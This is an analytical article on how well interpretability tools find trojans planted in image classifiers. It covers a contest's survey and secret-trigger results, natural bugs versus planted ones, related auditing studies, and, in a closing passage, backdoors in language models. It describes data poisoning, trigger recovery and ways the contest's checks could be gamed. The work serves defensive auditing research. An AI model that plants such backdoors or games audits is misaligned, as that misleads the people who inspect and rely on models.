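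*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how common this situation is. It concludes a research programme of the US intelligence agencies that concentrated on inspecting finished models, because many organisations get their models from others and can see little or nothing of how they were trained. The programme's methods for detecting trojans from a network's weights worked best on smaller models when reference models were available.

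Subtracting a clean classifier also removes any associations it shares with the trojaned one. If both learned from ImageNet to associate tennis balls with dogs, the difference for "tennis ball" will be close to zero, and TextCAVs will leave it off the list. Ranking words by the trojaned classifier alone would keep that association, but the user would have to find it among all the ordinary ones.

### What the crowdworkers recognised

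RFLA-Gen2 won the survey test and set a new record. FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. FEUD's average, calculated from the scores that Reese and colleagues list, was 45%, so neither FEUD nor the two tools below it reached 49%. The table compares FEUD with the best single tool from 2023.

| Trigger | What FEUD's caption described | FEUD | Perturbed generator (2023) |
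|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | A yellow object with a face | 82% | 62% |
| Clownfish | A clownfish in water | 92% | 93% |
| Green star | A green star-shaped object | 45% | 37% |
| Strawberry | Fruit with a bite taken out | 17% | 10% |
| Jaguar | A dog in grass with a toy | 13% | 1% |
| Elephant skin | A plate of food with bananas | 5% | 16% |
| Jellybeans | A dog in a basket with a cake | 27% | 6% |
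| Wood grain | Birds on a tree branch | 5% | 26% |
| Fork | A fork on a plate | 85% | 98% |
| Apple | A blue and green object in someone's hands | 3% | 61% |
| Sandwich | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% | 99% |
| Donut | Three donuts in a bag | 76% | 61% |

FEUD's average is 3 points lower, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 17 points lower to 11 points higher. Without the apple, FEUD would lead by 2 points.

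Reese and colleagues say that FEUD was meant mainly for patches and struggled with other kinds of trigger. Their figures support this only for styles, on which people averaged 12.5%, the chance rate. People averaged 63% on natural features, slightly more than the 59% on patches.

In some of the failures, the target class seems to have appeared in the pictures despite the penalty. The jaguar trojan makes the classifier output "vizsla", a dog breed, and FEUD's caption described a dog. The elephant skin trojan's target is "ice cream", and FEUD's caption described food.

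Only 45% of people chose the green star, even though FEUD's caption names it. Anyone who had read the caption would surely have picked the star, so participants probably saw only the pictures. If so, the survey didn't directly measure the value of FEUD's captions, which an engineer would have read. TextCAVs had the opposite handicap because its entry contained only words. A question with "fork" as an option is trivial if "fork" is among the five words, but if it isn't, people have no shape or colour to help them.

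### The guesses at the secret triggers

The entrants did much better than the survey would suggest. Five of them made 20 guesses between them, and the organisers accepted 15.

| Trigger | Target class | Trigger success rate | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Wooden spoon |
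| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | Barrel (wrong) | Carrot | Basket (wrong) | Carrot | Carrot |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | White dog (wrong) | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | Boxing gloves (wrong) | Christmas tree (wrong) | Potted plant | Potted plant | Flowerpot |
| Accepted | | | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain these results, because the entrants had no options to choose from and chairs have no obvious connection to salmon. The chair trigger worked on fewer than one photograph in five, the lowest success rate of all 16 trojans, yet four of the five entrants identified it.

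The two entrants who compared the network with a clean classifier got all eight of their guesses right, while the other three got seven out of twelve. This fits the idea that the comparison helps, but the entrants also differed in tools, skill and presumably the time they spent. FEUD and Prototype Generation show that most of these triggers can be found without a clean classifier.

SNAFUE's result contrasts sharply with the 2023 survey, in which 77% of people picked the right natural feature from its photographs. The entrant may have been looking at photographs that resembled the target class, since boxing gloves are associated with punching bags and a barrel looks rather like a drum. The survey's list of options would have helped people avoid such wrong answers, because they couldn't choose boxing gloves if the list didn't include them.

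### Flowerpots and Christmas trees

The organisers counted both of RFLA-Gen2's looser answers as correct. If they had required the exact object, it would have scored two out of four. Prototype Generation would have scored four if they had accepted a Christmas tree, which is a plant and often stands in a pot. Moore and Shriver's own page gives FEUD's last guess only as "Plant", which would also cover plants that aren't in pots.

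"Wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" are also ImageNet classes. They may have come from RFLA-Gen2's list of confused classes, in which case the tool had found the class closest to the trigger. This seems a reasonable way to identify a potted plant, but it would fail for a trigger that resembles none of the 1,000 classes.

The organisers could have settled the doubtful cases by pasting potted plants, empty flowerpots, loose greenery and Christmas trees into new photographs and counting how often each made the classifier output "punching bag". If empty flowerpots had worked as well as potted plants, "flowerpot" would have been at least as good an answer as the official one. The contest report doesn't mention such a test or any rule for near-matches.

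### Specialists and crowdworkers

TextCAVs came third with crowdworkers but found every secret trigger. A plausible explanation is that specialists get far more out of the tool than untrained people do. Crowdworkers saw a fixed list of five words, but a specialist who sees "cutlery" and "ladle" on the list can type in "spoon", "fork" and "knife" and immediately find out how sensitive the classifier is to each. Nicolson and colleagues consider the tool ideally suited to this kind of interactive debugging, and cite its success on the secret triggers as a sign of its potential.

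But the two tests used different trojans. The survey included patches and styles, while all the secret triggers were natural features, which people had found easiest in 2023. TextCAVs could have done very well on the four disclosed natural features and badly on the styles, and still have finished third. Comparing its secret result with its survey average therefore doesn't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the type of trigger.

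An experiment could separate the effects of experience and further testing. Researchers could give the tool's words for the four secret target classes, with no list of options, to crowdworkers and to specialists who have never seen the network. A second group of specialists could also run the tool. The gap between the crowdworkers and the first group of specialists would show what experience adds, and the gap between the two groups of specialists would show what further testing adds. The contest entrants would still be a special case, because four of the five teams had built or modified the tool they used, and few engineers will know a tool that well.

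Four triggers are also too few to rank the entrants. Someone who can name 75% of such triggers in the long run has a 32% chance of getting four out of four. By Wilson's method, four correct answers are compatible with a long-run rate of 51% to 100%, and three with a rate of 30% to 95%. The difference between RFLA-Gen2 and SNAFUE is larger, but it comes from three triggers and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25 in a two-sided sign test).

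### Knowing the answers in advance

In the survey test, entrants knew what their pictures were supposed to show, so they could change a penalty, run the tool again and check whether the result looked more like jellybeans. If, for example, each run has a 10% chance of producing a recognisable fork, 20 runs have an 88% chance of producing at least one. Someone who knows the trigger is a fork can tell which run to submit, but an engineer looking for an unknown bug can't tell which of the 20 runs to pick.

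Entrants could have tuned their tools to the known triggers without being dishonest, since any developer tries out settings on the examples they have. The rules required code that reproduced the pictures, which shows that the final settings work but not how the entrant chose them. The record of more than 49% was therefore set on twelve known triggers, and the score could be lower on new ones. RFLA-Gen2's results on the four secret triggers are some evidence that it also works on triggers it wasn't tuned on, though only for natural features.

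The organisers could have avoided the problem by running each entrant's code, unchanged, on a second network with new triggers, and surveying people about the resulting pictures. The competition in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* scored entrants on a private set of triggers. Unlike the image contest, it also included a case with no trojan, to catch tools that report a trigger where there isn't one.

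The secret test has a different weakness, since an entrant could pass it without an interpretability tool. If the organisers poisoned photographs at the same rate as for the disclosed natural features, they relabelled about 850 ImageNet photographs for each secret trigger. The photographs and their original labels are public. An entrant could run the trojaned classifier on the whole training set and collect every photograph that it labels "coho salmon" but ImageNet labels as something else. Even if the trigger worked only as often as it does on held-out photographs, about 150 of the collected photographs would contain a chair. For the potted plant, the number would be about 340.

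The choice of objects also allowed a shortcut. All eight natural features, disclosed and secret, are among the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of photographs that researchers often use to train object detectors. Anyone who noticed that the four disclosed ones were in COCO could have pasted each of the remaining kinds of object into some photographs and checked whether the classifier answered "punching bag". Casper had worried about this kind of clue when he withheld the detector's name.

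The contest report doesn't describe anyone using either method. "Barrel" and "basket", two of the wrong guesses for the carrot, aren't COCO categories, so the two entrants who made them probably weren't working from that list. But the rules allowed both methods. If the organisers had tried them beforehand, they would have known what results a tool had to improve on.

### After the contest

In *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, an interview published by Carnegie Mellon University, Shriver called FEUD "still very experimental", and Moore said they wanted to do more experiments and write a paper. The winning team moved on to the trojans that no one had solved. Yun, Jung and colleagues (2024) presented their work on styles, *Style Trigger Visualization via GAN and Style Transfer Networks for Robust AI*, at a Korean data-mining conference that November.

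Other researchers have continued to use diffusion models to recover triggers. *DISTIL* (2025) argues that searching over individual pixels produces noise instead of the real trigger and raises false alarms on clean models. FEUD starts with such a search and then cleans up the result. *DISTIL* instead searches outside pixel space, and it needs no clean training images.

Reese and colleagues' January 2026 paper appears to be the most recent to report survey scores on the twelve trojans, and those scores are FEUD's from the 2024 contest. RFLA-Gen2's record still stands, apparently because nobody has tried to beat it in a newer survey on the benchmark.

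## Judging whether success on planted triggers carries over to real bugs

One contest entrant guessed that boxing gloves made the classifier label an image "punching bag". The organisers marked the guess wrong because the planted trigger was a potted plant. But boxing gloves often appear in photographs of punching bags, so a network trained on such photographs may well label a pair of gloves on a sofa "punching bag". If this classifier does, the entrant found a real bug.

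A tool that shows people a natural bug loses points for it in both the survey and the contest. The effect is probably larger in the contest, because entrants could name anything, while the only wrong answers available to survey participants were distractors that the researchers had chosen without looking for natural bugs. Some of the other rejected guesses would be worth testing. For example, "white dog" has no obvious connection with coho salmon, so it would be a surprising discovery if white dogs caused the classifier to give that label.

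### Right answers for the wrong reason

The scoring also misses the opposite error, in which a synthetic picture looks like a fork but affects the classifier through something else, such as a texture on the handle. Casper and colleagues warn that nobody can tell without more testing whether a picture works through recognisable features or "hidden motifs".

With a planted trigger, this error goes unnoticed. A participant who answers "fork" is right because the researchers trained the classifier to respond to forks, even if the tool's picture worked for an unrelated reason. An engineer who made the same mistake with a natural bug would believe that forks cause the error when only the texture does. The survey scores may therefore overstate how often people would be right about natural bugs, and the survey can't measure by how much.

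### Testing a guess on the classifier

The same experiment can expose both errors. For the boxing gloves, it would go like this:

1. Cut the gloves out of perhaps 20 photographs of different pairs. The photographs must not come from the tool, since the aim is to find out whether gloves in general have the effect.
2. Paste them into 200 held-out photographs of other things, varying the size and position, and count how often the classifier answers "punching bag".
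3. Subtract how often it gives that answer for the same 200 photographs with nothing added.
4. Repeat with control objects of similar size and colour, such as red cushions, because covering part of a photograph can change the label by itself.
5. Repeat everything with a clean classifier.

The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented).

| Pasted object | "Punching bag", trojaned classifier | "Punching bag", clean classifier | Likely explanation |
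|---|---|---|---|
| Potted plants | 38% | 1% | The planted trigger |
| Boxing gloves | 24% | 23% | An association from before the tampering |
| Christmas trees | 15% | 1% | The trojan extends to similar objects |
| Red cushions | 1% | 1% | No association |

An engineer looking for bugs would keep the gloves, which someone looking for trojans would discard. Comparing with the clean classifier only helps to establish where an association came from, so the engineer can skip this last step when checking whether gloves cause errors.

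With 200 photographs, a result of 24% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, easily small enough to distinguish it from 1%. Variety among the gloves matters more, because if all 20 pairs were red, the experiment couldn't show whether the result was due to gloves or to red leather.

Success on one photograph is weak evidence. When Casper and colleagues collected earlier attacks that used pasted objects, they left out one involving traffic lights and flies because its examples had not caused the intended error. Their description differs slightly from the 2021 result with the bee and the traffic light, but if they meant the same attack, that result did not hold up.

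Pasting also creates unnatural pictures. The classifier learned the fork trojan from unaltered photographs, so it may respond to forks on tables but not to a fork floating in the sky. The engineer can therefore take real photographs with forks that the classifier labels "cicada", paint over the forks, and count how many photographs still get that label. If most do, the table probably caused the error.

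### Why a search for trojans also finds ordinary bugs

Methods such as Neural Cleanse and TABOR, which security researchers call trigger inversion, work backwards from an output to a trigger. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds of the US intelligence agencies' trojan programme, especially as the models grew larger. This is encouraging for synthesis tools, which rely on the same kind of search. But the task in the programme's detection rounds was to determine whether a model contained a trojan. A recovered trigger can help with this even if it looks like noise to a person, as TABOR's pictures did in the 2023 survey.

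The programme's researchers also found that models develop exploitable weaknesses without an attacker, by learning shortcuts such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" and say they complicate defence by making it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. A natural trojan is a false alarm for a defender looking for sabotage, but an engineer would want to find it. The programme's researchers concluded that some of their methods could help find and fix such flaws.

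Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no method can separate planted triggers from natural features without assuming something about the data or the attack. They illustrate this by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats. A classifier trained on the resulting dataset is more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appears in another photograph. Every label in the training set is still correct, and the same data could have come from people who like to photograph cats in hats.

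They also give two examples of triggers that nobody planted. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, adding antlers to pictures from other classes makes a classifier more likely to label them "deer". Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". The antlers are the better example of a bug, because a picture with a tennis ball added does contain a tennis ball.

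If planted and natural triggers are the same kind of thing, a tool that can find one should in principle be able to find the other, though whether it does also depends on how strongly the classifier has learned each trigger.

### How strong planted associations are

Casper and colleagues concede that finding trojans may be much easier than debugging real systems, because planting one tends to create a strong association. They cite Khaddaj and colleagues for this, who define the strength of a feature by how much one more training example changes the model. Let g(k) be the average performance, on pictures with the feature, of models whose training data contained exactly k other pictures with it. The strength is then

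s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that a trojan's trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of training pictures. They reason that a model trained without poisoned pictures doesn't respond to the trigger, while a model trained on all of them does, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between.

The researchers tested the assumption on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. For each version, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data, then measured how well their estimate of the trigger's strength separated poisoned pictures from clean ones, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Seven versions scored between 97% and 99.9%, and the other scored 60.9%. A random half of that version's data already contained so many poisoned pictures that adding one more made no difference. When the researchers trained on 30% of the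 data instead, the score rose to 99.3%.

This supports Casper's concession only indirectly, because the attackers in these experiments poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data, compared with less than 0.1% per trojan in the 2023 benchmark. The assumption also applies only to comparisons between equally common features. The classifier learned to connect forks with cicadas from about 850 relabelled photographs, but it may learn to connect dogs with grass from many thousands. Even if each dog photograph has a smaller effect than each relabelled one, the natural association could be stronger.

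So the concession applies more to the stickers than to the natural feature trojans. The smiley sticker is extreme, changing 96% of labels, whereas the fork changes fewer than a third.

### What else the benchmark makes easier

In the benchmark, users know which label to investigate, and every trigger is something people can name. With a real bug, users may not know which label is affected, and the trigger may be hard to name. However, the natural feature trojans do imitate the effect of biased data, a common cause of real bugs.

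Some natural bugs have a different cause. SNAFUE found that an ordinary classifier linked black and white birds with killer whales, and parallel lines with spatulas. The training photographs probably don't show these things together, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the network represents the two things in each pair similarly. They attribute two other links that SNAFUE found, between cats and "carton" and between children and "tricycle", to biased data, presumably because cats sit in cartons and children ride tricycles.

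Relabelling photographs imitates biased data, but none of the twelve trojans imitates the second cause. A high score on the fork and sandwich triggers is therefore better evidence that a tool can reveal a link between children and tricycles than that it can reveal one between birds and killer whales.

Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how strongly failing such an easy test should count against a tool, because the results could depend on the survey's design and on the choice of only twelve trojans. A tool may also fail because the test doesn't suit it. TextCAVs, for example, could do badly on a sticker that has no everyday name and still be useful for finding biased data.

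### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Other researchers have planted bugs and then tested tools without giving the tools or their users information about what to look for. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained or collected 24 unusual versions of a ResNet50 and 12 normal ones that differed only in the random numbers used during training. They tested four attribution methods and Caricatures, a synthesis method that draws what a layer of the network responds to in a given picture.

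They ran each method on 50 ordinary photographs and calculated an anomaly score for the model:

A = (average distance to the normal models' pictures) / (average distance among the normal models' pictures)

A program measured the distances with a formula designed to match how similar two pictures look to people. A method counted as detecting an unusual model if the model's average score was higher than those of all 12 normal models. The table gives the number of models detected, calculated from the published fractions.

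| What was unusual | Models | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy, restyled or adversarially altered pictures | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| A backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class numbers printed on training pictures | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred faces in training pictures | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
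| No training pictures for one class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods did well on the changes in the first row, but most of those changes also lower accuracy noticeably, so an ordinary test set would reveal them. The best method detected seven of the other 14 models. Even a normal thirteenth model would have about a 1 in 13 chance of getting the highest score, so Integrated Gradients could easily have found its single backdoor by luck.

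The results also don't support the idea that success on backdoors carries over to other bugs. Caricatures detected every backdoor but only one of the four models trained with printed numbers, while Integrated Gradients did almost the reverse. Someone who tested these two methods only on backdoors would have chosen the wrong one for the printed numbers.

In a second test, the researchers mixed 40 normal pictures with 40 that should make the model behave unusually, such as pictures with the backdoor's trigger, and checked whether the second group had higher anomaly scores. For backdoors, the attribution methods separated the two groups almost perfectly, scoring between 94% and 100%, where 50% is again chance. In the 2023 benchmark, by contrast, most attribution methods couldn't beat an edge detector. One likely reason for the difference is that comparing a map with those of normal models cancels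 out the edges that all of them mark. For the models with a missing class, only 2 of 33 results exceeded 70%.

Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy, so they put more weight on the failures than on the successes. Half of their backdoors came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data, and real models differ from one another in many more ways than their 12 normal ones did. The missing classes may be an unfair test because a network can learn most of what it needs to recognize a backpack from other objects, so there may be little for a picture to show. The tests also measured only whether a method's pictures changed, and a person who noticed a change might still not know what it meant.

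### People who don't know what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with people. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and gave one class in each dataset a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a misleading cue. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue to other pictures produced that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if every such rate was below 10%.

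When a picture contained the tag, attribution maps for the defective networks usually highlighted it. But an engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without it, so the researchers also compared the maps that sound and defective networks produced for untagged pictures. They used a similarity measure on which identical maps score 1. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, and Guided Backpropagation scored between 0.64 and 0.75. The researchers concluded that the maps gave no useful sign of the defect. These scores are hard to interpret because the main results don't include the similarity between maps from two sound networks.

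In the study with people, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 to 5, as in Adebayo's 2020 study. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible misleading cues. The three methods were SmoothGrad, an attribution method; TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user supplies, such as stripes; and a method that shows the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

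| What participants saw besides predictions | Sound, no warning | Defective, no warning | Sound, warned | Defective, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the defective classifier. The median rating fell from 4 to 3 with SmoothGrad and TCAV and stayed at 4 without an explanation, so these methods may have made people slightly more doubtful. But a one-point difference means little here, because warned participants who saw no explanation gave the defective classifier a higher median rating than the sound one.

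Only the warned participants who saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the defective classifier. This makes sense, since TCAV can test for stripes only if someone has thought of them. The trojan survey gave its participants more help than a warning, because it listed eight possible triggers.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied later the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), where they argued that the maps contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human judge with a trained classifier that predicts from one explanation whether the network it came from relies on a misleading cue. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 defective and 70 sound networks and tested it on 30 new networks of each kind.

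On simple computer-drawn shapes, the judge identified the defective networks from Integrated Gradients maps with 99% to 100% accuracy. It did so even for pictures from unrelated classes that didn't contain the cue, although the maps showed nothing that a person would notice. On a second set of shapes, its overall accuracy was 72% to 83%.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a serious problem with the similarity measure. In tests on artificial maps, random noise scored 0.965 at marking a known cue, compared with 1.0 for perfect maps. This weakens the numerical part of the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, but it doesn't affect the ratings people gave.

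The reply doesn't solve the engineer's problem either. The judge had learned from 70 networks with the same cue, so the cue was unknown only to a human viewer. A judge of this kind also flags a network as defective without identifying the defect.

### Results on classifiers without planted triggers

The most direct evidence comes from running the tools on ordinary classifiers and testing what they find. Casper and colleagues did this with 5,000 SNAFUE searches, pairing each ImageNet class with the five classes that the untrojaned ResNet18 most often confused with it. These searches also supplied the photographs for their captioning test.

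The researchers pasted each photograph into pictures of the source class and counted how many labels changed to the target class, after subtracting the errors the network made anyway. Of the 50,000 photographs, 3,451 (6.9%) worked at least half the time. As a control, they cut pieces from photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way. A higher share of these pieces, 10.4%, worked at least half the time.

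The control is a demanding standard because it used pieces of the target class. To make an envelope look like a carton, for example, it pasted in pieces of cartons, which makes "carton" a partly correct answer. SNAFUE excludes pictures that the network associates with the target class, yet its photographs reached the same success rate about two thirds as often as the control did. But the experiment doesn't show how well arbitrary photographs would do after the same screening. The pasted pictures covered 15% of the image, nearly twice the area of the planted stickers, and when two classes are easily confused, hiding part of the object may be enough to change the label. Testing random photographs of the same size would have shown how much of the 6.9% comes from hiding the object.

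SNAFUE did much worse between unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of traffic-related object, because a car's vision system might overlook a pedestrian in this way. Only one of 1,000 photographs worked at least half the time. For 87 of the 100 pairs, at least one photograph fooled the network on at least one picture, but that is easy to achieve with ten photographs and many pictures per pair.

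The planted smiley sticker works on nearly every photograph, while SNAFUE found almost no natural triggers that worked even half of the time between unrelated classes. This rough comparison fits the view that planted stickers are unusually strong. But the planted fork would also work less than half of the time, and SNAFUE may have missed strong natural triggers, since it returned only two of the four planted stickers even when they were in its collection.

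SNAFUE also reproduced earlier discoveries. Casper and colleagues knew of nine successful attacks in which researchers had fooled an ImageNet network by pasting one natural image into another. People had designed all nine by hand, some with the help of synthesis tools. SNAFUE found working photographs for all nine without human help, and in most cases they showed features similar to those the earlier researchers had identified. The earlier attacks show that synthesis tools have led people to bugs that nobody planted, but because all nine are known successes, they don't show how often such a search fails.

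### Tubes in chest X-rays

Nicolson and colleagues tested TextCAVs on a bug somewhere between planted and natural. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise conditions in chest X-rays, including atelectasis, or lung collapse. From the training data for a second network, they removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They left the other labels unchanged, but every remaining patient with a collapsed lung had a device, so the network could learn to detect devices instead of lung collapse.

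On ordinary test data, the second network was worse at recognising lung collapse, scoring 0.68 to the first network's 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. On test data with the same bias, it scored 0.81. A hospital that selected its test patients in the same way would have thought the defective network was the better one.

The researchers then ranked 5,000 sentences from medical reports by how strongly each network associated them with lung collapse, and read the top 50. For the biased network, 44 of the 50 mentioned support devices and two related to lung collapse. For the standard network, the numbers were 13 and 28. An engineer who had only the biased network would almost certainly have noticed the support devices, so in this case she wouldn't have needed the standard network for comparison.

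This is better evidence about biased data than a smiley sticker, because the researchers created the bias only by leaving patients out. The bias is still extreme, and they knew what it was when they labelled the sentences.

The 13 sentences from the standard network are closer to what an engineer would face in practice. They may reveal a real bug, if that network also uses tubes as a sign of lung collapse, or they may be noise. Nicolson and colleagues point out that sentences unrelated to a condition can come from an imperfect translation between the two networks or from noisy gradients. Testing the standard network on X-rays that show tubes but no lung collapse would help distinguish a bug from noise. If it predicted lung collapse more often for those patients than for similar patients without tubes, the sentences would have pointed to a real bug.

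### Language models

In their 2024 contest report, Casper and colleagues name language models as a next step for this kind of test and mention a sister contest at the same conference in which entrants looked for trojans in them. Part of the task is easier with text, because an auditor can read a recovered trigger instead of guessing what a blurry picture shows. But the auditor of a language model may not know what bad behaviour to look for, whereas an image classifier has a fixed list of outputs to search. Reese and colleagues report that detection methods often fail when researchers move them from images to language. They add that a trigger in a large language model can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and they consider traditional detection methods obsolete for such models. A high score on image triggers such as forks and smileys is therefore very weak evidence that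 a similar tool would work on a language model.
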